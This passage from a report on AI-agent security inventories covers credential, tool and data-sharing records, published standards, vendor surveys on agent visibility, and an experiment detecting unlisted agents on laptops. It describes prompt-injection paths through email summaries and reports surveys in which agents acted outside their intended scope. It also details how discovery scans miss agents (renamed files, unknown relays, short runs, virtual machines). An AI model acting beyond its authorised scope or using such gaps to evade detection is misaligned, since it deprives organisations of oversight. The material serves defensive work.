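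Both ideas are useful for finding dangerous combinations but much less useful for ranking them. The refund agent reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and sends replies, so it has the full trifecta, like the support agent. But its database login returns only the sender's own orders, so a successful attack would leak far less. An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. For example, one that reads strangers' emails and can issue vouchers could lose the retailer money without access to any private data. After applying the yes-or-no test, somebody should look at the rest of the record, including how many customers could be affected, which actions the agent can take and what limits apply.

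The record also helps a team choose which part of a combination to remove. For the support agent, limiting each lookup to the sender's own record helps much more than restricting replies to the sender, provided that the mail system can detect forged addresses. Restricting replies does very little because the attacker is the sender.

The lists can be hard to join because the same agent may appear as "svc-support-02" in the database, as "Support Helper" in the mail console, and under the vendor's name in the contract. Nobody can then tell that the three entries concern one agent, so each AI system needs a single identifier that appears in every list. The joined records also have to show how data moves from one agent to another. Suppose one agent reads incoming email and writes summaries, and a second reads the summaries, looks up customers and sends replies. The first has no private data and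 the second never sees an email directly, but a stranger's text can still reach the second through a summary.

The combination also changes over time. One team might approve the mailbox in March and another the export tool in September, each for sensible reasons. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that people who work with agents increasingly ask which tools an agent should have, which data it may process, and whether the combination stays within the authorised task. They argue that existing access-management systems cannot determine the last of these because they were not built to evaluate combinations of tools and permissions as an agent works. A joined inventory at least lets a team ask whether the combination is still within the task each time somebody changes the record.

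### What published schemes ask for

Zeltser and Yu's AI Defense Matrix has the widest coverage. It is a grid of eight asset classes by six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and an organisation marks each of the 48 cells as covered, partial or absent. Zeltser lists the current classes as AI-workload platforms, coding and orchestration tools, AI-generated code, AI traffic, models, training data, runtime data, and agent identities. A later survey of security teams uses this grid.

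The matrix is for finding gaps in a security programme and does not specify the fields of a record. An organisation with a list of its agents could truthfully mark "agent identities, identify" as covered without knowing how old any key is. Zeltser and Yu also include a class of assets only if defending it takes something specific to AI, and leave ordinary assets to an older companion, the Cyber Defense Matrix. This avoids duplication, but the retailer's customer database, the asset most worth stealing, would presumably count as ordinary and so appear in a different matrix from the agent that can read it.

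An AIBOM covers a smaller subject in more detail. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors extended SPDX, a widely used format for listing software components, to cover AI. They considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. The model fields cover identifiers, licences, architecture, training details, evaluation and known limitations. The dataset fields cover origin, size, collection, preprocessing, intended use, bias and sensitive content. Only five fields are compulsory for a model and six for a dataset, because the group wanted a format that real projects could fill in. The retailer could learn a good deal from these fields about the model inside its support agent, but nothing about the static key, the twelve actions or the mailbox.

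In May, the G7 (2026) issued its first guidance on bills of materials for AI, with minimum elements grouped into clusters. OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* lists seven: the document's own metadata, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls, system properties and performance metrics. Credentials, tools and data-sharing have no clusters of their own, though parts of them could fit under security controls or system properties. The guidance is voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains.

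ETSI's standard is broader and contains firm requirements. Developers, operators and those who control the data "shall" keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including "their interdependencies/connectivity", which comes close to requiring joined lists. An AI system must have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and the risk of those permissions must be assessed. But the standard does not list the inventory's fields, and it has no provisions about agents' tools. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. It remains voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

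NIST's Cyber AI Profile is still a draft, and NIST's work on agent identity is at an even earlier stage. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST released a concept paper on agent identity on 5 February 2026 and aims to produce a practical guide from a laboratory demonstration with commercial products. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now summarises those comments and invites more. However, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on agent identity, followed in October.

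| Scheme | Data | Credentials | Tools | Data-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Defense Matrix (Zeltser and Yu) | Training and runtime data | Keys, scopes and delegation | Plugins, MCP clients and servers | Traffic to AI services |
| Questions in Kurtz and Krawiecka | What the agent may process | Only as access in general | Which tools the task needs | Omitted |
| SPDX fields (Rajbahadur and colleagues) | Training and test datasets, in detail | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
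| G7 clusters | Datasets | No cluster | No cluster | No cluster |
| ETSI | Assets and their connections | Permissions only as needed | Omitted, except as external components | Where and how the system uses and stores users' data |
| Cyber AI Profile (Megas and colleagues), draft | Training data, prompts, retrieved data | Keys and permissions | Integrations | Data flows |

A team that wants the full record has to combine these schemes and add fields of its own. Neither the AI Defense Matrix nor the ETSI standard calls for recording a credential's age or the gap between permissions granted and used, though these are among the easiest facts to collect. People in the field seem to think permissions need more work. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked areas of work by importance. Frameworks for managing and auditing what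 agents may do came third, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell security assessments or tools for monitoring agents, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

### What a buyer cannot find out

The support agent's record lists the provider's suppliers as "unknown", and the record for an agent bought from a vendor would have more such gaps. The vendor may rent its model from a second company, which runs it on a third company's computers. The vendor may not know how long the third company keeps its logs. The vendor may also refuse to describe the agent's instructions and guardrails, because competitors could copy them and attackers could study them. A furniture retailer that buys on standard terms has little power to demand these details.

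The standards give buyers only limited help. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and much of what a buyer wants to know comes under "should". Developers shall document the design of their systems, but sharing that documentation with the organisations that operate the systems is only a "should". The documentation should include the sources of training data, the guardrails, the retention time and the likely ways of failing. Developers should also log changes to the system's instructions, and "can" share the log. Buyers are in a stronger position on personal data. Operators shall tell users where and how the system will use, access and store their data, including whether anyone uses it for retraining, and an outside developer shall give the operator that information. Under this standard, the retailer could demand to know where its customers' emails go, but could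 only request the list of guardrails.

Even a willing supplier may provide answers that nobody can check. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts by a team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to write AIBOMs. The team's first form had ten categories, from training and testing to deployment and ethics. Many entries relied on statements by the model's publisher that the team could not verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to repeat at scale. The team then tried the approach on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Llama 3.3, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Many of the questions still required unpublished or unverified information, so having a copy of a model is evidently not enough to learn what went into it.

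The team proposed letting each answer carry its source, a web address, a confidence level and notes, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. Developers and deployers would get separate questions, because developers control the training data and deployers control the servers and patches. The team also concluded that even a complete list of ingredients does not show how they interact to create a vulnerability. It then built automated tests that produce evidence about the model itself, such as whether a file has changed or contains code that runs on loading. These tests do not cover retrieval connectors or the tools that coordinate an agent's work, so they would not find the support agent's main problem. Nathanson and colleagues worked with models that the laboratory could run itself, and a customer who only sends requests to a provider's service could do few of these checks.

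Contracts may slowly improve matters. Morgan Lewis says the G7 guidance may become a reference point for procurement and vendor contracts. Suppliers will find it harder to refuse a buyer that asks for the elements on a published list than one that sends its own questionnaire, but they may not all fill in the list properly.

Until then, "undisclosed" is a useful entry if it comes with the date of the request and the name of the person who accepted the gap. Similarly, ETSI says an operator that uses a poorly documented component must be able to justify the decision in writing, assess the risk and put mitigating controls in place. The retailer can decide what goes into the support agent's transcripts, even though it cannot find out who handles them after the provider receives them. If the lookup tool stopped returning phone numbers, which the agent rarely needs to answer an email, most of those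 numbers would never reach the provider or its suppliers.

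## What security teams report about their own knowledge

Few organisations seem to have records as complete as the one for the support agent. The evidence comes mostly from surveys in which vendors, consultancies and trade groups ask security staff what they know about their own AI systems. *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that security leaders told the consultancy PwC they felt least prepared for threats to AI systems.

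In a survey, people can report fairly reliably on matters such as what worries them, what they have bought and who makes the decisions. But they cannot say what share of their company's AI systems they have listed, because they don't know about the missing ones.

### What companies protect, and with what

Zeltser and Yu, who devised the AI Defense Matrix, published their AI Security Decisions Report in September 2026, along with the questions and data. Over 300 security professionals volunteered to take part after a public call that the SANS Institute announced in July, so they probably think about AI security more than most of their colleagues.

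In *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) writes that respondents most often protected AI with general-purpose security tools and processes they already had. Features built in by AI and cloud providers came next, followed by controls built in-house and then products made for AI security. Vendors' surveys had similar results. In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026), 75% of chief information security officers (CISOs) relied on existing controls. In Wiz's *AI Security Readiness*, a survey of 100 cloud and security staff, 13% had adopted tools that check the configuration of AI services.

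The assets least likely to have dedicated controls were the orchestration layer that connects a model to tools and data, runtime data such as prompts and memory, and agent identities. For the furniture retailer's support agent, these would be the harness, the customers' emails and the static key. However, a dedicated control is one set up specifically for that asset, so a company that keeps its agents' keys in the same well-run vault as all its other keys could truthfully answer that it has no dedicated controls for agent identities.

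Respondents most often named runtime data and agent identities as their main worries, so Zeltser suspects that existing controls have not caught up in these areas. This is weak evidence, since respondents may worry about whatever is in the news. But fewer than half of the companies with AI-generated code had a dedicated control for that either, and almost no respondents worried about it. Respondents evidently don't worry about everything that lacks a dedicated control, which gives Zeltser's suspicion some support.

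### What agents may do, and who can check

Several surveys from the autumn of 2026 asked about agents in more detail. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, apparently conducted for the security company Illumio. Of these respondents, 70% said their AI could now decide and act in cases that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. This figure doesn't show how much agents can do without approval, since it would include a company that lets an agent reset passwords but approves everything else by hand. Roughly three in ten respondents would let an agent change live production systems with nobody checking its work.

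In the same survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Because the sponsor, sample and date were the same, the 35-point difference must come from what each question asked. The narrower question matters more for an assessment, because nobody can work out which permissions an agent uses without a log of what it did.

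Two other surveys found similar gaps in the logs. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for agents and the interfaces they call. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that just over 46% of them could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's last 30 days. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) covers a survey by that security vendor of 2,800 executives and practitioners in ten countries, two in five of whom said they could not reconstruct what an agent had done. The three questions differ and all three companies have something to sell, but the answers are close enough that 40% to 50% is probably about right for companies like those surveyed.

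The surveys agree much less about how agents log in. EMA found that 3% of companies let agents share or inherit credentials from users or service accounts. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found that 21% of organisations governed agents' access through shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions. Pogorelec's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which sells tools for building APIs. Three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other API client, and about four in ten had not worked out how to handle agents' credentials and identity. Palo Alto found that 53% log agents' activity under a developer's identity or personal access token.

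These figures can all be accurate. EMA seems to have asked mainly about policy, since another 32.2% said they required unique identities but did not consistently enforce the requirement. Some of their agents presumably share credentials too. Palo Alto asked about software development, where a coding assistant often runs under the programmer's own account. Anyone quoting one of these figures should say which agents it covers and whether it describes policy or practice.

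EMA's most quoted result is that 65% of companies had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. Of all companies, 29% reported measurable impact and 36% a near miss, according to TechInformed. The 29% is about 59 companies. According to Cequence's press release, all the companies surveyed had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents, so a small firm with one chatbot can learn very little from the result.

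### From 6% to 90%

Most of the surveys ask about "visibility", and the answers vary widely. In the Purple Book Community's survey of more than 650 senior security leaders, published on the website of the security vendor ArmorCode, 90% of organisations claimed full visibility into their AI footprint. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope supported, only 6% of 1,253 professionals claimed complete visibility.

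Cybersecurity Insiders defined complete visibility as seeing all AI activity, "including prompts, uploads, API calls, and MCP communications". Forty-five percent of respondents instead chose an option for teams that see managed applications but have blind spots for shadow AI. Some of them might well have reported full visibility of the AI their company uses if the question had been less specific.

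Two surveys by Okta, which sells identity software, got very different answers. In *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools. In the other survey, 47% of CISOs were confident that they could identify all the agents in their environment. The respondents differed, as the executives included people in charge of data and engineering. The questions also differed, as listing every agent is harder than having a general view of AI tools. There is no way to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

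Security teams tend to claim less knowledge when asked whether they keep an actual list of their agents. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) found that 21% of organisations had a fully maintained inventory of agents and MCP connections, although Akto's press release described this as 21% having "visibility". A year later, 47% of EMA's respondents said they lacked a reliable agent inventory. This may reflect some progress, but "reliable" is also an easier standard to meet than "fully maintained". In the Postman survey, fewer than a quarter of respondents kept a list of their agents, but only a quarter had agents calling their APIs in production, so many of those without a list may have had few agents to put on one.

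| Survey | Sponsor or publisher | Respondents | Claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple Book Community | ArmorCode's website | 650+ senior security leaders | Full visibility into the AI footprint | 90% |
| Okta, executives | Okta | 292 executives, 2026 report | Confident in visibility into AI tools | 90% |
| Zorz | Apparently Illumio | 1,100 decision-makers, October 2026 article | Visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 84% |
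| Mascellino | Cequence | 202 leaders, September 2026 article | A reliable agent inventory | At most 53% |
| Okta, CISOs | Okta | 306 security executives, June 2026 | Can identify all agents | 47% |
| Akto | Akto | 2025 report | A fully maintained inventory of agents and MCP connections | 21% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | Netskope | 1,253 professionals, early 2026 | Sees all AI activity | 6% |

Publishers also choose how to group the answers. Okta's 47% falls below 30% if only "strongly agree" counts. Cybersecurity Insiders states that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted, but that 91% includes 24% who can block some actions in advance. EMA groups the middle answers with the confident ones. It reports that 94% were "at least somewhat confident" their agents had no more access than they needed, then contrasts this with the 32.7% who gave agents only the access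 they need. Either grouping helps companies that sell a remedy, because counting the middle answers as bad makes the problem look bigger and counting them as confident makes the respondents look more complacent.

This is a reason to read the surveys' questions, but not to discard the surveys. Deloitte, which sells governance advice but no discovery product, also found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear boundaries and audit trails.

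The samples are harder to judge. Cybersecurity Insiders gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, the usual figure for a random sample of 1,253 people. It says the sampling was stratified but doesn't explain how it recruited respondents, and the margin doesn't account for differences between people who answer security surveys and people who don't. Results for single countries can be based on very few people. Okta reports that only 12% of American security chiefs felt fully aligned with their board on AI risk, but Americans made up 14.1% of its 306 respondents, or about 43 people, so the 12% represents about five people.

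### Agents nobody has found

Suppose the retailer lists 40 agents but runs 60. Its coverage is 67%, but its security team doesn't know about the other 20 and would report that the list is complete. If the team then searches and finds ten more, coverage rises to 83%, but an honest team becomes less confident that the list is complete.

In a January survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation, 82% of the 418 respondents reported that they had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year. Token Security, which sells software that discovers agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questionnaire. The press release's title, "82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments", makes the result easy to misread, because the agents that respondents reported are no longer unknown. A company that never looked for unknown agents would be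 among the other 18%.

In the same survey, 68% were highly confident in their visibility into agents, so at least half of the respondents must have been confident and also have found agents they didn't know about. Both can be true, because a team may feel confident because it has just searched. It is more worrying that 41% had found unknown agents several times, which suggests that either the earlier searches missed some or staff kept adding new ones.

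EMA's respondents seem too certain. Only 1% were unsure whether an agent had acted out of scope, although 47% had no reliable list of their agents. Some of the companies that reported no such action could not have known. The true share of companies where an agent acted out of scope is probably above 65%, counting trivial cases as well as serious ones. Cybersecurity Insiders acknowledges a similar problem with its finding that 23% of organisations have agents deployed without IT's knowledge, since a company cannot know about unapproved agents it cannot see.

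Security teams' admissions of ignorance are more believable than their claims of knowledge. TechNadu's *AI-Native App Boom Creates Security Blind Spots and Major Security Risks* describes a survey of 500 security practitioners, two-thirds of whom said they had no method for identifying where their organisation used large language models. Practitioners generally know whether they have such a method, but they can't know that it finds every use, for much the same reason Herley gave about security itself.

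### Executives are more confident than their staff

One widely repeated result is that 80% of executives are confident about AI security, compared with 40% of practitioners. It comes from a March 2026 report by Manifest, a software supply chain company. According to Williams (2026), in *Manifest flags AI readiness gap between execs & AppSec*, the respondents were judging only whether their organisation was prepared for AI-related supply chain threats, such as a tampered model or dataset. Manufacturing.net's summary of the report, *Beyond the Black Box*, gives the same percentages for those who believe their "AI posture" is mature. An organisation could be ready for tampered models and still have the support agent's export tool. Williams gives no sample size and does not say whether the executives and practitioners worked for the same companies.

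Other surveys found a gap in the same direction. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,878 IT and security practitioners for the software company OpenText and published the results in March. In that survey, 65% of top executives said their organisation had tools or processes to respond to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injection, compared with 35% of staff, according to Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*. The SANS Institute (2026) found in its AI survey that half of leaders believed a formal programme existed, while practitioners disagreed. That survey covered 536 practitioners but only 57 senior executives, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, so chance alone could move the leaders' figure by about 13 points. The gap between leaders and staff is probably real, but its size is unknown.

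Executives may be overconfident because they mostly see policies. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* found that 66% of 113 CISOs had a dedicated AI policy and 71% had not tested their AI systems. A director who reads the policy has some reason to feel reassured, but an engineer who knows that nobody has tested the system has a stronger reason to doubt its security.

Practitioners can also be wrong. A developer may not know that the legal department negotiated a 30-day limit on transcripts. The two groups may also use words differently. ISMG (2025), a media company that covers security, got different answers from business leaders and security leaders about how much AI their companies used. It wondered whether the business leaders had missed some deployments or the security leaders had a broader idea of what counts as "production". Asking both groups for facts, instead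 of how confident they are, would help. For example, asking an executive and a developer at the retailer to state the age of the support agent's key would show whether either of them knew it.

### When each department holds part of the record

According to Zeltser, the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not established accountability yet, so about a quarter of the organisations had no one primarily accountable. In Okta's survey of CISOs, 20% left each team to manage the agents it had deployed.

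Procurement, legal, engineering and the identity team each hold part of an AI system's record, and each can do its own job well without the other parts. A combined record mainly helps whoever has to answer the board's question, but everyone else does most of the work of keeping it current.

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, found this reluctance in interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies used AI in their core business. Ten described departments that worked in silos, and ten wanted clearer responsibilities. Some said that departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance, especially for keeping the documents up to date, and thought another department should do it. They saw the work as administration that distracted them from their main goals.

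A discovery tool might find the support agent and its static key, but somebody would still have to decide that the agent should lose its export tool and persuade the web team to remove it. Divided ownership can therefore leave a record incomplete even at a company with good software and plenty of money. Okta's survey lists "silos between AI and security teams" (33%) and "lack of visibility into AI identities" (48%) as separate barriers, but the silos may be causing the lack of visibility.

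The survey provides only weak evidence that unclear ownership causes poor protection. In Zeltser and Yu's data, respondents at organisations that had not established accountability, a small group of roughly 40, were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. A company might also lack both an owner and controls because it has only just begun to use AI. Zeltser thinks many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about AI security.

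Naming an owner for each agent doesn't solve every problem, either. In the Postman survey, companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to name an owner for each agent and to keep an inventory. Yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that don't design APIs first at all. The API-first companies also run many more agents, and Postman warns that its results show correlation, not causation. Finding out what an owner changes would require following companies before and after they appoint one, which none of these surveys did.

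People also disagree about who the owner should be. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent should own the outcome, while the CISO should own the guardrails, including what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. In practice, the blame seems to be moving towards the CISO. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, describes a survey of 600 CISOs by the security vendor Trellix, in which 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown that year and 69% worried about their own liability. The owner needs the authority to demand records from legal, procurement and engineering, because otherwise they can be blamed for gaps that only other people can fill.

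An internal owner cannot obtain information that a supplier won't reveal. Ten of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees said they had to have "blind faith" in third parties' compliance, and participants felt that even a site visit did not let them fully trust a supplier's governance. Certificates did not reassure them much. Some described bonuses that depended on passing, and auditors who discussed problems with the company before writing anything official. A company in this position cannot vouch for any supplier assurances it passes on to its own customers.

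It can be unclear which company is responsible for an AI system, as well as which department. Some participants were certain that the AI provider was ultimately accountable, wherever its data came from and whoever built the parts. Others thought that so many companies contribute to an AI system that it is unclear who is responsible for the whole. The interviews covered fairness and regulation as well as security, and the fifteen participants were recruited through the researchers' own professional networks, which is too small and narrow a sample to show how common this problem is.

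## Experiments on finding unlisted AI systems

A company can name an owner only for an AI system it knows about. Finding the others is partly administrative, because somebody has to ask each department what it uses. It is also a technical problem, because an agent on an employee's laptop can look almost exactly like ordinary software. To study how far software can solve this problem, Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows laptops and ran it against agents they had written themselves.

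### How much AI use is unapproved

Surveying employees can reveal AI use that their security team doesn't know about. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a University of Melbourne study partly funded by KPMG. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and over half avoided revealing when they used it. The true shares may be higher, since people who hide their AI use at work may also hide it from a survey. However, these figures don't distinguish someone who once pasted a paragraph into a chatbot from someone who runs an agent with access to company files.

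Figures from vendors and news sites vary widely. Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, surveyed 6,000 employees and found that between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's governance, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 59% of more than 1,000 American employees told Cybernews they used tools their company had not formally approved, including 93% of executives and senior managers. The two surveys' results may differ partly because an IT department can know about a tool that lacks formal approval.

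IBM, which sells security products, studies organisations that have suffered breaches. In its 2025 report, one in five reported a breach due to shadow AI, and only 37% had policies to manage or detect it (IBM, 2025). A year later, shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous share (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). All 602 organisations in the newer sample had suffered a breach (IBM, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled*, 2026), so the 43% figure doesn't apply to companies in general.

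Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) explains that scans of customers' code repositories by the security vendor Snyk found an average of 0.080 models and 0.241 AI components of all kinds per repository, so about a third of the components were models. Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) misleadingly claims that most security programmes see only about a third of their organisation's AI. That would be true only if security teams listed their models and nothing else. Canale and Soulis repeat the claim as evidence that most unapproved AI goes unfound, but the figure doesn't measure that.

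Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) found in its scans that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% ran two or more AI coding environments. Snyk warns that these servers may be missing from a company's central inventory, but it did not count how many were missing.

### What an agent leaves on a laptop

Canale and Soulis sort agents and related software into nine classes:

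- command-line coding agents
- desktop agents
- code editors built around AI
- AI extensions for ordinary editors
- programs that run models locally
- AI browsers and browser extensions
- frameworks for building agents
- home-made agents
- infrastructure such as MCP servers

The classes overlap, since a coding agent can run inside an editor and start several MCP servers.

They also distinguish six layers of traces: the software's identity, such as a file name or publisher's signature; its installation records; the running process, with any programs it has started; its current network connections; configuration files; and the history Windows keeps of programs that ran.

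On the test laptop, the commercial agent Claude Code left traces in all six layers. A short home-made Python script with similar behaviour left only two traces: a connection to Anthropic's service and a command shell (a program that runs typed commands).

Suppose an analyst in the furniture retailer's warehouse writes a forty-line Python script that sends late-delivery complaints to a model and runs whatever commands the model returns. The script has no installer, so the software inventory lists only Python, which the analyst already had, and Windows' history records only that Python ran. To find this agent, a security team has to notice what the script does while it runs, or find a setting that points to a model provider.

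Each of the usual discovery methods can see some classes and not others.

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | AI websites, and any agent that contacts a known provider through the company's network | Local models, laptops elsewhere, and which program made the connection |
| Software inventories | Desktop agents, AI editors and other installed products | Home-made agents, most MCP servers, and whether anyone uses a product |
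| Endpoint scans, which examine the laptop itself | Something of all nine classes | Agents in virtual machines or the cloud, and agents that finish between scans |
| Identity logs | Agents with a registered identity or an OAuth grant | Agents that use an employee's login, or a static key for an outside service |
| Cloud account listings | Agents built on a cloud platform, in accounts the company has connected | Agents on laptops, and accounts nobody has connected |

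Network logs also don't show which systems are approved. If the retailer's approved refund agent and the unapproved warehouse script use the same provider, the logs show only two connections to that provider. Identifying applications from the logs also depends on a catalogue. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's tool for discovering cloud applications can recognize more than 31,000 of them but no others.

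Microsoft's products show how the methods cover different AI systems. According to Microsoft, its identity directory covers agents made in Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, a separate inventory lists agents built on those platforms and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and its security software discovers more than 20 supported agents on laptops. A company could buy all three and still miss the warehouse script, because the script is neither a supported product nor built on one of those platforms.

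### Behavioural twins

Security software has long caught unknown malware by its behaviour, but agents can be hard to identify this way because developers' tools behave much like them. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages. Similarly, the command `npm install`, which programmers use constantly, downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts.

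Canale and Soulis divide everything an observer can see about a running program into its identity and its behaviour. Its identity consists of names, such as those of the product, its publisher and the remote service it contacts. Its behaviour is everything else, including which programs it starts and how many connections it makes. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities.

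For example, the analyst might copy the warehouse script and replace the model's address with that of a courier's tracking service. The copy opens the same kind of connection at the same intervals and runs the same commands, but it isn't an agent, because no model chooses what it does. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both scripts the same way, so it either wrongly flags the copy or misses the agent.

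Canale and Soulis say themselves that their argument is trivial. How much it matters depends on how closely real agents resemble real scripts, and they concede that a better detector could use some differences between the two. A model's reply arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the reply ends. They count both patterns as behaviour, so the argument doesn't rule out a detector that recognises them. They cite research in which a system analysing encrypted traffic could often tell which agent had produced it. They tested only two simple behavioural rules and left stronger ones for later work.

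Knowing which service a program contacts isn't enough to identify an agent either, because a chat program may contact the same one. Their tool, Agent Detector, therefore looks for a program that contacts a known model service and also starts a shell. It also uses evidence from settings, installed software and history. Its catalogue has 39 AI tools and 184 entries for the services that agents contact.

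### Twelve agents on one laptop

The experiment used 12 synthetic agents, small programs that leave the same kinds of traces as real agents. Most contacted a real model service every few seconds with an invalid key, so the service refused each request and charged nothing. Most also kept a shell open and sent it harmless commands. Three more programs were AI components but not agents: one loaded software for running models, one was only an MCP server, and one called a model but had no tools.

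The experiments included nine benign workloads to test for false alarms. Three were identical to agents except that they contacted ordinary services instead of models. Five were routine programming tasks, such as downloading and building code. The ninth was a loop of ordinary commands that had inherited a setting normally used to direct programs to a model provider.

Canale and Soulis observed each workload for 24 seconds, during which Agent Detector scanned three times and the simpler detectors checked about once a second. They ran everything on one laptop, five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. The table shows what happened in most of the five runs with an ordinary user's rights.

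| Detector | What it looks for | Agents found (of 12) | Components found (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | A program file with the name of a known AI tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | An interpreter, such as Python, with a secure web connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | Any program with a secure web connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
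| Agent Detector | A known AI service or tool, combined with other traces | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They missed the agent that used a local model and the one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. Renaming a program file to `updater.exe` got another agent past the narrow rule. The broad rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer, which were already running on the laptop.

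Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how reliably it finds agents. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and with administrator rights it missed one of these in every run. Earlier versions had done worse: one falsely flagged the loop with the inherited setting, and the next found none of the four agents whose providers share internet addresses with other websites. Canale and Soulis fixed both faults after seeing the results, so five of the 21 agents and benign workloads were no longer independent tests. The signature detector's score of zero is weak evidence against it, because none of the synthetic agents was a named product and it did find real AI tools on the laptop.

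Agent Detector missed three additional agents entirely. One reached its model through an unknown relay (a server that passes requests on to a provider) whose address was written into the script. Another finished its five-second run before the scan. The third ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. The behavioural rules detected the agent that used the relay, because they don't depend on which service a program contacts. A company worried about unknown relays might therefore want a behavioural rule as well, despite the false alarms.

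The experiment included too few trials to establish a detection rate. The 12 agents were not a random sample of real ones, and even if they had been, finding all 12 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. Canale and Soulis don't treat the results as a ranking of detectors. The false-alarm figures depend heavily on how many twins they chose to include. The experiment, run on one laptop, proves that a rule can confuse an agent with `npm install`, but it can't show how many unlisted agents a typical company has or how often a thousand employees would receive mistaken warnings. Canale and Soulis propose running the detector silently at a company for a few weeks to find out.

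### What a scan catches depends on when it runs

To connect to a provider, a program first looks up the provider's name and receives a numerical address. Windows stores the name and address for a short time. Many providers share addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector can recognise a connection to one of these providers only while Windows still has the name stored.

To measure how long the detector could identify a connection, Canale and Soulis ran agents that kept one open for six minutes. The detector could identify connections to Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq for two to five minutes. For OpenAI it could do so for about one minute, and in one of three attempts it never identified the connection. Anthropic publishes addresses reserved for its own service, so connections to it stay recognisable.

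These limits matter because Agent Detector normally scans once an hour. Suppose an agent opens one connection at a random time and holds it for more than an hour, and no other program looks up the same name. The next scan has at most about a one-in-twelve chance of falling within the first five minutes of the connection. The chance is about one in sixty with OpenAI's one-minute limit.

Many agents work intermittently. In another test, an agent called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. The detector scanned it 40 times at random intervals and found it 15 times. If hourly scans have independent chances of success, eight of them would find an agent that worked like this all day about 98% of the time. They would have only about a 6% chance of finding a script that ran like this for ten minutes and never again. Repeated scans are therefore much better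 at finding recurring activity than one-off jobs, but a one-off job can still send a customer database to an outside provider.

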